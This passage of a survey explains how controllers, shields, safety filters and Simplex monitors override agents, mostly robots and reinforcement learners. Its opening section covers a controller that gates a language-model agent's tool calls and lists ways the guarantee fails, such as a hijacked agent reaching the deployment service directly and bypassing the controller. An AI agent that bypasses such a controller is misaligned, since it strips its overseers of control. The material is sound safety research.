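Gu and Zhu examine this dependence for a controller that stands between a language-model agent and its tools. The agent proposes tool calls, such as running a test or deploying a software release, and the controller admits or refuses them. Tool results and human decisions are uncontrollable events. An approval works like a ticket that one deployment uses up, so a hijacked agent cannot reuse it, however persuasively it words the request. Gu and Zhu prove that the real system stays safe if the model matches it closely enough, and they describe five ways in which it might not:

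- The model starts with an approval that nobody gave.
- The software mistakes a command to delete the live database for one to delete a test copy.
- The list of forbidden states omits leaked credentials.
- The agent reaches the deployment service directly, without going through the controller.
- An incident suspends all releases, but nobody reports it to the controller.

In all five cases, the controller could follow its model perfectly while the real system became unsafe. The proof also doesn't cover harmful content inside a permitted action, such as a hidden flaw in approved software.

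The procedure can also expose mistakes in the design of the agents' task. Gu and Zhu found one in a software rollout that always runs to completion once started. If an incident suspends releases partway through, the new software still goes live. Starting the rollout is then like taking road c, and a safe controller could never allow it. Gu and Zhu fix this by splitting the rollout into two phases, so that the controller can refuse the second.

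Even with a perfect model, the maximally permissive controller may not interfere least in practice. Gu and Zhu show this with an agent that may propose again after a refusal. Suppose the agent goes straight to its goal half the time and otherwise proposes to enter a side room. Once inside, it proposes a forbidden action nine times in ten and leaves one time in ten. Entering the room is safe, so the maximally permissive controller allows it and then has to refuse the forbidden action nine times on average before the agent leaves. The agent enters the room in half of its runs, so this controller averages 4.5 refusals per run. A stricter controller that never lets the agent into the room averages one refusal per run.

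For a language-model agent, every refusal requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu prove that the ratio between the two controllers' costs can grow without limit. They show how to compute the controller with the lowest expected cost from an estimate of what the agent will propose. This controller only adds prohibitions to those of the maximally permissive controller, so a bad estimate can increase the number of refusals but cannot make the system unsafe. The calculation assumes that a refusal doesn't change the probability that the agent will propose each action, which may not be true of a language model.

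### Disabling and commanding

A controller that can only disable events cannot make robot B reverse out of the corridor. The system is nonblocking because either robot could back up, but both may wait forever. Many real controllers do issue commands. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) extended the theory to include *forcible* events, which the controller can make happen before anything else does.

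An event can be forcible without being controllable. For example, air traffic controllers can order a plane to land within 15 minutes, but they cannot prevent it from landing eventually. Reniers and Cai therefore replace the controllability condition with a weaker one. After each permitted sequence, either every uncontrollable event that can occur must stay within the permitted set, as the original condition requires, or the controller must be able to force an event that stays within the set and exclude all events that are not forcible.

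Suppose the controller in the shipment example could order the agent to leave L3 before any delay occurred. Step 2 would no longer have to delete L3, and road c would reopen. The agent would gain a route but could no longer decide when to leave L3. It would gain the route only if the order took effect in time, which would not happen if the road were already closed for repairs.

Reniers and Cai proved that a largest permitted set still exists if the controller may leave several forcible events open and let something else pick one. Their algorithm must track the states that survived only because of a forcible event, since a later round may delete the state that event leads to. In practice, though, a controller forces one event at a time, and Reniers and Cai point out that a maximally permissive controller then generally does not exist. In the corridor, sending A back and sending B back would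 each resolve the conflict, but neither solution permits everything the other does, so the theory doesn't determine which robot should give way.

### When the controller misses events

This section has so far assumed that the controller observes every event. If it can't observe some events, it has to give the same instructions after any two sequences that look the same to it, and there may no longer be a single controller that leaves the agents the most freedom.

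Suppose a robot can load a heavy crate and can enter a lift that cannot carry the crate. The controller can lock the crate store and the lift. If a sensor reports when the robot has loaded the crate, the controller can leave both open and lock the lift only after loading. Without the sensor, it must keep either the store or the lift locked. Each solution is safe, and neither can permit anything more without becoming unsafe. Merging them would leave both open and let the robot take the crate into the lift, so the argument that guaranteed a unique largest set fails here.

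Ramadge and Wonham offer a stricter condition as a fallback. If the controller permits a sequence, it must also permit every possible sequence that produces the same observations. Sets of sequences that meet this condition can be merged safely, so there is again a largest one. In the crate example, permitting the robot to enter the lift empty would mean permitting it to enter with the crate, so under this condition the controller locks the lift.

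The fallback can be restrictive. In Ramadge and Wonham's example of two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections, the controller can't detect one of the crossings between sections. The rule requires only that the vehicles never occupy the same section, but the computed controller holds the second vehicle at the station until the first reaches section four. Computing controllers under partial observation is also much harder in general (NP-complete or worse).

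There may also be no best solution when messages take time to arrive or when events can happen simultaneously. Both conditions are common among robots. The corridor conflict, for example, began when two robots proposed to move at the same moment.

### Around a learning agent

A controller's prohibitions limit what a learning agent can try. The usual guarantees that such an agent will find the best policy require it to keep trying every action in every state. Permanently banning an action in some state breaks this requirement, so the agent may settle for a worse policy.

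The route-dependent supervisor in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* can avoid this problem. In one example, a robot's faulty motor drive is more likely to malfunction if the robot turns right twice in a row, so the supervisor blocks a right turn only directly after another one. The robot can still try a right turn from the same position on another visit. It can therefore learn the value of every action, even though the rule restricts its behaviour throughout learning.

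Other rules can keep a robot from finding the best route. Suppose a robot on a four-by-four grid may move right only immediately after moving up twice. It can then never move right in the two lowest rows, so it may miss the best route. The paper gives an exact condition for telling the two kinds of rule apart before learning starts. The designer can build the supervisor without knowing how the environment works, but checking the condition requires a known environment with no randomness, which excludes many of the problems for which people use reinforcement learning.

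The best policy the robot can learn this way is the best one for the unrestricted task, and it may include two right turns in a row. If the motor still needs protecting after learning, the supervisor will have to block part of the robot's learned plan.

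## How does a controller replace an unsafe action as it happens?

A shield replaces unsafe actions after the agents propose them, whereas some controllers only disable actions. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built the first shields for several agents that learn at the same time. Their agents choose from a short list of moves. Robots that choose speeds or accelerations need a different method, the safety filter, which changes a command only as much as safety requires. A third design, Simplex, transfers control from an untrusted program to a simpler one.

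### Building a central shield

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compute the shield before learning starts:

1. The designer describes the environment coarsely, as an automaton that records only what matters for safety. For a team of rescue robots, a low-resolution satellite image of the terrain might be enough.
2. The designer writes the safety rule in *linear temporal logic*, a language for rules about sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". "Always not unsafe" means that the agents must never reach an unsafe state. Software turns the rule into a second automaton.
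3. The software combines the two automata into a *two-player safety game*. In each turn, the environment produces an observation and the controller picks a joint action. The controller loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state.
4. The software computes the *winning region*, which contains every state from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.

While the agents are running, the shield lets a joint action through if it leads to a state in the winning region. Otherwise it executes a joint action that does.

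The winning region can be smaller than the set of safe states. A fast robot one metre from a wall is in a safe state because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the winning region if it needs two metres to stop. The computation therefore accounts for future states, as Ramadge and Wonham's does.

If the agents start inside the region and the coarse model is right, they never reach an unsafe state, even while exploring. The shield needs only the agents' state and proposed actions, so it works with any learning algorithm.

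### Two senses of minimal interference

The shield should restrict the agents as little as possible. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues take this to mean that it corrects a joint action only if that action is unsafe, and then changes as few agents' actions as possible.

Their example has two agents in a row of six cells, with blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, where robots A and B met in the corridor. Each can move left, move right or stay. The coarse model records only the distance between them. Suppose blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left. They would collide, so the shield replaces (stay, left) with (stay, stay). Only orange receives a penalty of −1, because the shield changed only its action.

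The second criterion doesn't always determine which agent the shield should correct. The joint action (left, left) is also safe and changes only one action, but it changes blue's, so blue would have to retreat and take the penalty for orange's move. If the agents instead propose (right, left) to swap cells, stopping both changes two actions, while sending either one back changes only one. Under this criterion the shield would send one robot back, which could clear the corridor, but the criterion still doesn't determine which one.

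### Collisions and rewards in the experiments

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested their shields on six benchmark problems. Four were grid maps on which two agents had to reach their targets. An agent earned 100 points for arriving and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. The agents used CQ-learning, in which each agent learns mostly on its own and considers the other only where they conflict. The table gives averages after 1,000 training episodes, without and with the central shield.

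| Map | Fewest possible steps | Steps without / with | Reward without / with | Collisions without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 / 7.0 | 89.5 / 93.9 | 0.4 / 0 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 / 12.1 | 89.0 / 88.4 | 0.2 / 0 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 / 28.4 | 30.4 / 73.9 | 0.9 / 0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 / 12.0 | 84.8 / 88.4 | 0.3 / 0 |

The shield prevented every collision and improved the reward on three of the four maps. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions may make learning more stable. On the Pentagon map, the agents became slightly slower. But on the MIT map, independent Q-learning, a simpler algorithm in which each agent ignores the other, had no collisions without a shield and got a higher reward (77.3) than CQ-learning did with one. On the other three maps, independent Q-learning collided often.

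When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues increased the collision penalty for independent learners instead of using a shield, the agents still collided, and on two maps they stopped pursuing their targets.

The central shield ran only on these four maps, because the software could not compute one for more than two agents. The other two benchmarks each had four agents, which learned with the MADDPG algorithm, and used several smaller shields that each covered part of the space. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents collided about 207 times on one benchmark and 14,419 times on the other, while the shielded agents never collided. On the second benchmark, though, the unshielded agents earned more reward despite their collisions, so the claim that shielding doesn't compromise learning is a little too strong.

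Later work has kept the central shield as a standard of comparison. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates its main advantage with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only (1, 1) is unsafe. If the team earns most from (1, 0), a central shield can allow it because it checks both choices together. A separate shield for each agent has to forbid 1, since the other agent might also choose 1. In tests on six benchmarks, Adalat and colleagues used a centrally controlled learner with a central shield as the upper-end baseline for reward. Their decentralised method came close to that baseline, at least where ordinary separate shields could also be used.

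Shields also help a single agent facing an opponent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in a grid world where an agent must reach a goal without being caught by a pursuer. The agent learned to do this quickly with a shield computed for the pursuer's worst possible moves, but never learned to avoid the pursuer effectively without it.

### Safety filters

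For a robot that can choose any speed, a list of safe and unsafe actions is of little use. A safety filter instead works with a safety margin h, a number that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows the margin to shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α sets how cautious the filter is. The function h is a *control barrier function* if some available command always satisfies this condition. A robot that starts with a positive margin and always satisfies the condition never crosses the limit. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh.)

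Suppose a robot is 10 m from an obstacle and must stay at least 4 m away, which leaves a margin of 6 m. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 × 6 = 3 m/s. The filter reduces a request for 5 m/s to 3 m/s and leaves a request for 2 m/s unchanged. If the robot keeps requesting 5 m/s, two seconds later it is about 6.2 m from the obstacle and the limit has fallen to 1.1 m/s. With an α of 1, the filter would have allowed the original request, and the robot would have had to slow down later and more sharply.

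In general, the filter chooses the command u that minimises

‖u − u_proposed‖²

among all commands that satisfy the condition. This is the action projection that Markgraf and colleagues studied, with the barrier condition defining the safe actions. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control barrier function based quadratic programs for safety critical systems*, wrote the problem as a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly, and demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

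Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, give a central version for a group. The controller collects every robot's proposed acceleration and finds the permitted accelerations with the smallest total squared change. Each pair of robots has its own constraint, based on whether they could still brake in time. If their maximum decelerations are a₁ and a₂, their distance is d and the minimum distance is D, their closing speed must not exceed

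√(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D))

If two robots are 10 m apart, must stay at least 4 m apart and can each brake at 1 m/s², they may approach each other at up to about 4.9 m/s. A central filter has to check this limit for every pair of robots, which means 45 pairs for ten robots and 4,950 for a hundred. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the central filter mainly as a starting point for filters that run on each robot.

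Filters of this kind have overridden real robots for years. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where outside users run their own programs on small robots over the internet. The filter changes users' commands only as much as needed to prevent collisions, and updates them more than 30 times a second. In one experiment, ten robots swapped positions with the filter running.

### Switching to a trusted controller

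Shields and filters correct one action at a time, while the Simplex architecture temporarily replaces the whole decision-maker, so it is an interruption in the sense used earlier. Its designers originally wanted a safe way to test new controllers on critical systems. It combines a capable but untrusted controller, a simple trusted one, and a monitor that switches between them. The design still matters for machines that learn because, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), complete verification of realistic learning systems remains out of reach, so the practical aim is to limit when they may act.

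Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design on two machines in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. In the first, a neural network balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds. An index below 1 meant that the trusted controller could still recover the pendulum, so the network could stay in control. At 1, the monitor switched to the trusted controller, and it returned control to the network only when the index had fallen below 0.1. Without this gap, control might switch back and forth constantly, which can itself make a machine unstable. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control of it, the trusted controller recovered it, and the network then resumed.

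The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor using a laser scanner and a camera. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe controller capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The first two steps are closer to a safety filter than to a switch, since the network still steers. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more but reached the end of the corridor, and the caps limited its speed near the walls.

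These tests were small. As a compromise, Nesti and colleagues made the zones at the rover's sides smaller than those in front, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compare the weaknesses of safety filters and Simplex. Safety filters can cause chattering, which is rapid switching between commands. Simplex lets the untrusted controller act only within the region from which engineers have certified that the trusted controller can recover, so a poor estimate of that region makes the monitor intervene too early. Jäger and colleagues give the monitor several trusted controllers and let it work out the safe region for the current context. Their system for path-following mobile robots stayed safe when they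 deliberately introduced faults. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the trusted and untrusted parts instead cooperate in interpreting sensor data.

### Which agent bears the correction?

When two robots are involved, rather than one robot and an obstacle, the controller has to divide the correction between them. How it does so depends on how it measures interference with each robot's intended action.

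Suppose two robots are 10 m apart and heading towards each other. They request speeds of 5 m/s and 1 m/s, but the filter allows a closing speed of only 3 m/s. Minimizing the total squared change takes 1.5 m/s from each, so the fast robot slows to 3.5 m/s and the slow one has to reverse at 0.5 m/s to make room for it. A rule that changes as few agents' actions as possible would correct only one robot, for example by slowing the fast one to 2 m/s. Both rules are described as minimal interference, although they distribute the correction differently.

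A designer can also set the division directly. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, multiply each agent's squared change by a weight. The lower an agent's weight, the more it gives way, and an agent with weight 0 makes the whole correction. With weights of 0.25 for the fast robot and 0.75 for the slow one, the fast robot would get about 2.75 m/s and the slow one 0.25 m/s, so neither would reverse. Remy and colleagues estimate the weights from records of how people behave around one another. The weights therefore reflect existing habits, such as who usually yields on a road, which may not be fair or efficient.

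An equal division of the constraint can also be impossible to carry out. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) points out that it may require more of a clumsy robot than that robot can do while underusing an agile one. The paper therefore limits each robot's share to what it can achieve. Wang and colleagues had earlier divided the constraint in proportion to each robot's maximum acceleration.

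When every robot runs its own filter, two robots may both swerve to avoid the same collision. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that makes at least one robot in each pair responsible for avoiding a collision. The program estimates how much each avoidance would burden each robot and chooses the assignment with the lowest total burden. Each robot then filters its own commands only for the pairs assigned to it. In a simulation with 100 agents, all of them reached their goals in 7.5 seconds, compared with 22.6 seconds when every agent tried to avoid every other.

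This is a large gain, but it comes from one simulated scenario in which Autenrieb and colleagues ignored the limits on acceleration. Their safety proof assumes that each robot can always find a command that satisfies its assigned constraints, and that no robot is too optimistic about what its neighbour will do. The second assumption matters because the neighbour may no longer be trying to avoid the robot. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) replaces the central program with an auction among the agents.

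### Safe but stuck

The shield in the six-cell example could execute (stay, stay) forever without breaking its rule. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues relied on the agents' rewards for reaching their targets instead of adding a nonblocking requirement like Ramadge and Wonham's.

Safety filters have the same problem, even with a single robot. Suppose the robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar. The robot proposes to drive straight ahead, and when it reaches the edge of the safe area, the nearest permitted command is to stand still. It then keeps proposing the same thing and stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses these unwanted resting points mathematically. Some are unstable, so a small nudge frees the robot, but others attract it from all nearby positions. The filter can also send a robot round in an endless loop or ever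 further away. For systems with two state variables, the paper shows how to tune the filter to rule out loops. Tuning α does not remove the resting points, because they are the same for every choice of α and of h.

Robots in a group can block one another. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines a deadlock as a situation in which every robot has stopped, the filtered commands keep them stopped, and none has yet cleared the shared danger zone. With two robots, only one needs to stay out of the zone, and it can be either one. An ordinary barrier function cannot directly express this either-or condition, because the function describing it has a sharp corner where the two options meet. The paper proposes a design that avoids deadlock in such zones.

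*LIVEPOINT* (2025) breaks deadlocks by slightly changing a robot's velocity. Its proof that a unique suitable change exists assumes that no two robots have the same velocity, so it doesn't cover two robots that have both stopped. As of January 2025, *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) listed a general way to avoid deadlock as an open problem, because the analysis becomes exponentially harder as robots are added.

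### Wrong models and impossible commands

All these guarantees depend on a model of the world. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues don't need a complete model, but their coarse model must include everything relevant to safety. If orange's wheels can slip on a wet floor and the model omits this, the shield may approve a "stay" that ends in a collision.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most shields assume the designer knows the system's dynamics, which is seldom true. Their shield uses a range for each uncertain probability. If a robot's wheels slip between 5 and 15 per cent of the time, for example, the shield must keep the robot safe at every rate in that range. They prove that the shield allows all policies that are safe across the full ranges, and only those. When they estimate the ranges from samples, the guarantee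 holds only with high probability. The method covers a single agent.

A sensor error alone may cause a safety filter to allow an unsafe action. If the sensor in the earlier example always overstates the distance by 2 m, a robot 10 m away appears to have a margin of 8 m, and the filter lets it approach at 4 m/s. The robot then slows down and settles towards a measured distance of 4 m, where its actual distance is 2 m.

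Sometimes no safe command exists. A robot moving at 5 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop. If it first detects an obstacle 10 m away, the filter's optimisation has no solution. For systems with linear dynamics, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues derive tests that engineers can run in advance to find where safety constraints conflict with the motors' limits (*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, 2026).

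Simplex depends on correctly estimating which states the trusted controller can recover from. Nesti and colleagues checked their estimate by varying the pendulum model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no state that the monitor would wrongly classify as recoverable. They acknowledge that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. Their monitor checked only the current state, although a single bad command could in principle push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Predicting one step ahead would prevent this, but they left it out because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in their tests.

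## What makes central overrides workable with many agents?

If ten agents can each be in 20 positions, they have 20¹⁰ joint states, or about 10 trillion. A computer that checked a million of these per second would take about four months to check them all, and adding an eleventh agent would raise that to six and a half years. Joint actions multiply in the same way. If each agent has five possible moves, ten agents have almost 10 million joint actions in every state.

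In practice, computations reach this limit with only a few agents. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) tried to compute a central shield for a line of three cars, only two of which were controlled by agents. They stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3 per cent complete.

Designers make central overrides workable with many agents by relying on features of the particular system. For example, distant agents may rarely affect one another, or many agents may be identical. Each shortcut works only to the extent that the system has the feature it relies on.

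### One shield per region

Collisions happen between agents that are close together, so ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the map into regions and compute a separate *factored shield* for each one. Each shield guards whichever agents are in its region at the time, up to a fixed maximum. In the row of six cells, one shield could guard cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6.

An agent needs both shields' approval to cross a border. Suppose blue stays in cell 3 while orange proposes to move left from cell 4. The software turns orange's move into a request to leave the right-hand shield and a request to join the left-hand one. Even if the right-hand shield approves the departure, the left-hand shield rejects the request to join because the agents would collide in cell 3. The software then gives orange the *default safe action*, which here is "stay".

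This default is safe only if the right-hand shield has kept cell 4 free, which means not letting a third agent in until orange has left. Every shield therefore has to account for the possibility that a departure will be refused. This is easy for robots that can stop on the spot. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in midair, so its designer would need another default, such as circling, and would have to reserve space for it.

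The shields must also be able to check the rule region by region. They can do this for collision avoidance, but not for a limit on how many robots may charge at once across the building, because no regional shield has the total count.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used factored shields to protect four agents instead of two, but did not test larger groups. On the grid maps where both kinds of shield worked, agents with factored shields took between 0.3 and 2 more steps to reach their targets. The average reward fell by less than 5 points on three of the maps, but on the MIT map it dropped from 73.9 to 38.0. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that agents lose time when they switch shields. The lost time explains little of the drop on the MIT map, where the agents took only 1.6 extra steps and lost one point for each.

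Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shields save little computation unless very few agents ever interact. If ten robots converge on a loading bay, the shield for that area has to cover all ten or keep some from entering. A later variant, dynamic shielding, merges the shields of agents that come near each other. According to Brorholt and colleagues, these shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they cannot guarantee safety indefinitely.

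### Relying on the other agents

Factored shields must exchange requests while the agents run. Brorholt and colleagues instead give each agent its own shield, which needs no communication. In their main example, cars drive in a line, and each car except the leader has an agent that decides every second whether to speed up, slow down or hold speed. The agent observes its car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars touch, both stop and their agents lose control.

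For most cars in the line, no individual shield can guarantee a safe gap in front, because a collision from behind could leave the car unable to control that gap. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each car assume that the car behind will never hit it. The last car has nothing behind it, so its shield needs no assumption. That shield guarantees that the last car won't hit the one ahead, which justifies the next car's assumption, and so on up the line.

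The order prevents circular reasoning. Suppose car A is safe if car B is, and car B is safe if car A is. Both statements hold even if both cars crash. In an ordered chain, each guarantee depends only on those the designer has already established. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the shields together enforce the group's rule, as long as each agent has a shield that works under its assumptions.

Separate shields take much less time to compute than a central shield. When researchers cut the maximum gap to 50 metres, they could compute the central shield for three cars in 78 minutes and the separate shields in 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, they computed one car's shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for every agent in a line of ten cars.

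Learning also became easier when the agents learned one after another. The experiments scored driving by the sum of the gaps between cars, with lower scores being better. A single shielded learner that chose all nine agents' actions together did only slightly better than random driving, which scored 71,871. Agents that learned in sequence scored 26,435. The best unshielded policy scored 16,854, but its cars drove so close together that they risked a crash.

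Like other separate shields, these still forbid some joint actions that are safe only when the agents coordinate. The designer also has to find the guarantees, a task Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". In their second example, ten chemical production units pass material to one another, and the two that supply consumers must never run dry. One of these two cannot meet peak demand from its outside supplier alone, so it relies on the units that feed it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required that none of the ten units ever run dry. The shields took less than a second to compute, but they enforce a stricter rule than the original.

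Adalat and colleagues removed the need for an ordering. Their *contract* gives each agent an obligation, and software checks that the obligations together imply the group's safety rule. It also checks that each agent always has at least one permitted action, and that every combination of permitted actions leads to a state where each agent still has one. Because the software checks every combination, two agents can safely rely on each other.

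In one benchmark, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back. An ordinary separate shield has to allow for a holder walking away, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. The contract requires the holders to stay on their plates, so the runner can go through. In three of the six benchmarks, including this one, the safety rule could not be split into ordinary separate shields at all.

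The agents need no central controller while they run, but the check before deployment uses a model that combines the environment with every agent's obligation, so the problem of 10 trillion states can return at that stage. The available contracts may also exclude the team's best safe behaviour. Adalat and colleagues considered only short obligations. Their learning program chose among the contracts that passed the check based on how much reward the team earned.

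Separate shields become harder to use when agents observe little. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, built shields that track every situation consistent with an agent's observations and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. They tested three randomly moving agents on a 4×4 grid where obstacles left only seven free cells. Without a shield, 97 per cent of runs ended in a collision, and with the most permissive shield, none did. But when agents could observe only one cell in each direction, in 41 per cent of runs this shield failed to find an action it could guarantee was safe, compared with 2 per cent when they could observe two cells. A stricter shield always offered an action, usually "stay", but all three agents reached their targets in only about 1 per cent of runs.

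### Deciding on a coarse model first

A controller can also save work by planning in larger steps. Banihashemi and colleagues use the express shipment that must reach a café without delay to show when this loses nothing. Their coarse model replaces roads with routes. Route A is road i then road a, route B is either b1 or b2, and route C is road i then road c. "Deliver" means unloading and getting a signature, and "delay" means either kind of delay.

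The controller for the coarse model permits route A, then route B, then delivery, and forbids route C because a delay might follow. The software then works out the details one coarse action at a time. For route A, it has to consider only road i followed by road a, whereas a controller computed directly from the detailed model would also have to examine road c and everything that might happen after it. Both approaches permit the same two journeys, one by b1 and one by b2.

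Banihashemi and colleagues prove that the two approaches always give the same result under these conditions:

- A coarse action is possible exactly when the agent has some detailed way of carrying it out, and the two models agree about the resulting situation.
- Each completed sequence of detailed steps belongs to only one coarse action, and further steps cannot turn it into a longer version of that action or into a different one.
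- The controller can enforce a choice between coarse actions exactly when it can enforce the corresponding choice between detailed ones.

Everything the agent does must also fall within the coarse actions, and the designer must be able to state the rule in coarse terms. A ban on road b2 alone could not be stated that way, because the coarse model does not distinguish b2 from b1.

The condition on enforceable choices is easy to break. Suppose a robot releases parcels into a chute, and each one falls into either the left or the right bin. If the coarse model treats "deliver left" and "deliver right" as separate controllable actions, its controller may permit one and forbid the other. The real controller can only prevent the release, so it would have to stop all deliveries to keep parcels out of the right bin. Banihashemi and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show why the condition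 is necessary.

They study a single supervised agent and report no computing times. They argue convincingly that the search becomes much smaller, but do not measure how much this saves for a fleet.

### Smaller controllers

A controller that software has computed can still be too large for people to understand, and engineers need to understand it to find mistakes in the model or the rule. *What Information Really Matters in Supervisor Reduction?* (Su, 2016) explains why a controller usually contains more than it needs. The controller's states record which events to disable, but they also track what the agents have done so far, and the agents' own states already contain some of that information.

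*Supervisor reduction* merges controller states that lead to the same decisions. It can merge two states if neither enables an event that the other disables, if they treat completed tasks consistently, and if any event possible in both leads to states that can also be merged. For the robot that must not take a heavy crate into a lift, the full controller may need 100 states if the robot has 50 possible positions, because it tracks each position with and without the crate. But the decision to lock the lift depends only on whether the robot has the crate, so two states are enough.

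The reduced controller permits exactly the same behaviour as the full one, provided the agents behave as the model describes. The merging relies on some events being impossible in certain states. If such an event occurs anyway, the two controllers may respond differently.

Su and Wonham showed in 2004 that finding the smallest equivalent controller is NP-hard. They also gave a faster method that does not always find the smallest controller, although Su reports that it does in many applications. Reducing a controller makes it easier to store and check, but the software normally has to compute the full controller first.

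If the agents are identical, the designer can avoid computing the full controller. *On Scalable Supervisory Control of Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems* (2017) gives identical agents the same event names, so "robot 7 enters the charging bay" becomes "a robot enters the charging bay". The software computes a controller for a template with a fixed number of agents and then translates the event names back. The controller's size does not depend on the number of agents. If only one robot at a time may use the bay, the controller needs just the states "free" and "occupied", whether the fleet has ten robots or a thousand.

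The method requires a condition that the designer can check easily. *Supervisory Control of Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems with Partial Observation* (2021) extends it to controllers that miss some events. The resulting controller permits nothing that the full one would forbid, but without a further condition it may forbid more than necessary. *Deciding Relabeling Observation Consistency in Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) points out that the method also avoids the recomputation that a single controller for the whole fleet would need each time operators add robots or remove faulty ones. The drawback of the shared names is that the controller treats all robots alike, so it cannot bar only robot 7 from the bay if that robot's brakes are weak.

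### A central override without a central machine

The merging technique can also divide a controller among the agents. In *supervisor localisation*, the software merges the central controller's states separately for each agent, considering only the events that the controller can disable for that agent. It can therefore merge states that differ only in what they forbid other agents to do. Each agent receives a small local controller that disables only that agent's events but may need to observe some of the other agents' events. The procedure also identifies these events, and so which agents have to communicate. Cai and Wonham (2013) prove in *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems based on State Tree Structures* that the local controllers together permit exactly what the central controller permits.

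They applied the method to a machine in which five robots pass silicon wafers between processing chambers and buffers that hold one wafer each. The machine has about 360 billion states, and its central controller has 3,227,412. In the localised version, each local controller has two or three states. One local controller prevents a robot from taking a wafer out of its chamber if the next buffer is full or either neighbouring robot is holding a wafer. Otherwise two neighbouring robots could pick up wafers meant for the same buffer and block each other.

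This result required manual design as well as localisation. Cai and Wonham first computed a separate controller for each rule, involving at most two robots, and localised those controllers. Together, the controllers could still let the machine get stuck, so they designed four coordinators by hand, with 4 to 10 states each, to limit how many wafers enter each part of the machine. They checked by computer that the whole arrangement matched the central controller. This check still involved a model of the whole machine, which they could handle because their software represents large sets of states compactly.

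Localisation allows each robot's own local controller to apply a central override, without a central machine. When a robot in the wafer machine proposes to pick up a wafer, its local controller can block the action because of something a neighbouring robot has done, and it does so in exactly the situations where the central controller would have. The override is central in the sense that the software derived it from a rule and a model for the whole group. Each robot communicates only with its immediate neighbours, so no single computer has to receive every report.

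The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly. If one robot picks up a wafer and its neighbour receives the message half a second late, the neighbour may already have picked up a wafer for the same buffer, leaving both stuck. A central machine that handled requests one at a time could still have approved only one of the two pickups.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
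|---|---|---|---|
| Factored shields | A rule that shields can check by region, and a safe default action | Safety, if the coarse model is right | Time at borders, and most of the saving in crowds |
| Ordered guarantees | An order in which each agent relies only on earlier ones | Safety without communication | Joint actions that are safe only through coordination |
| Contracts | A suitable set of obligations and a combined model | Safety, even when agents rely on one another | Behaviour that no available contract allows |
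| Coarse model | Models that match, including in what the controller can enforce | The same behaviour as the detailed controller | Rules that depend on finer details |
| Reduction | A complete controller | The same behaviour with fewer states | Any saving in computing the original controller |
| Templates | Identical agents and a condition checked in advance | A safe controller whose size does not depend on the number of agents | Different treatment of individual agents |
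| Localisation | A controller to divide, and instant messages | The same joint behaviour as the central controller | A single place to settle simultaneous requests |

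## How does the threat of an override change agents' choices?

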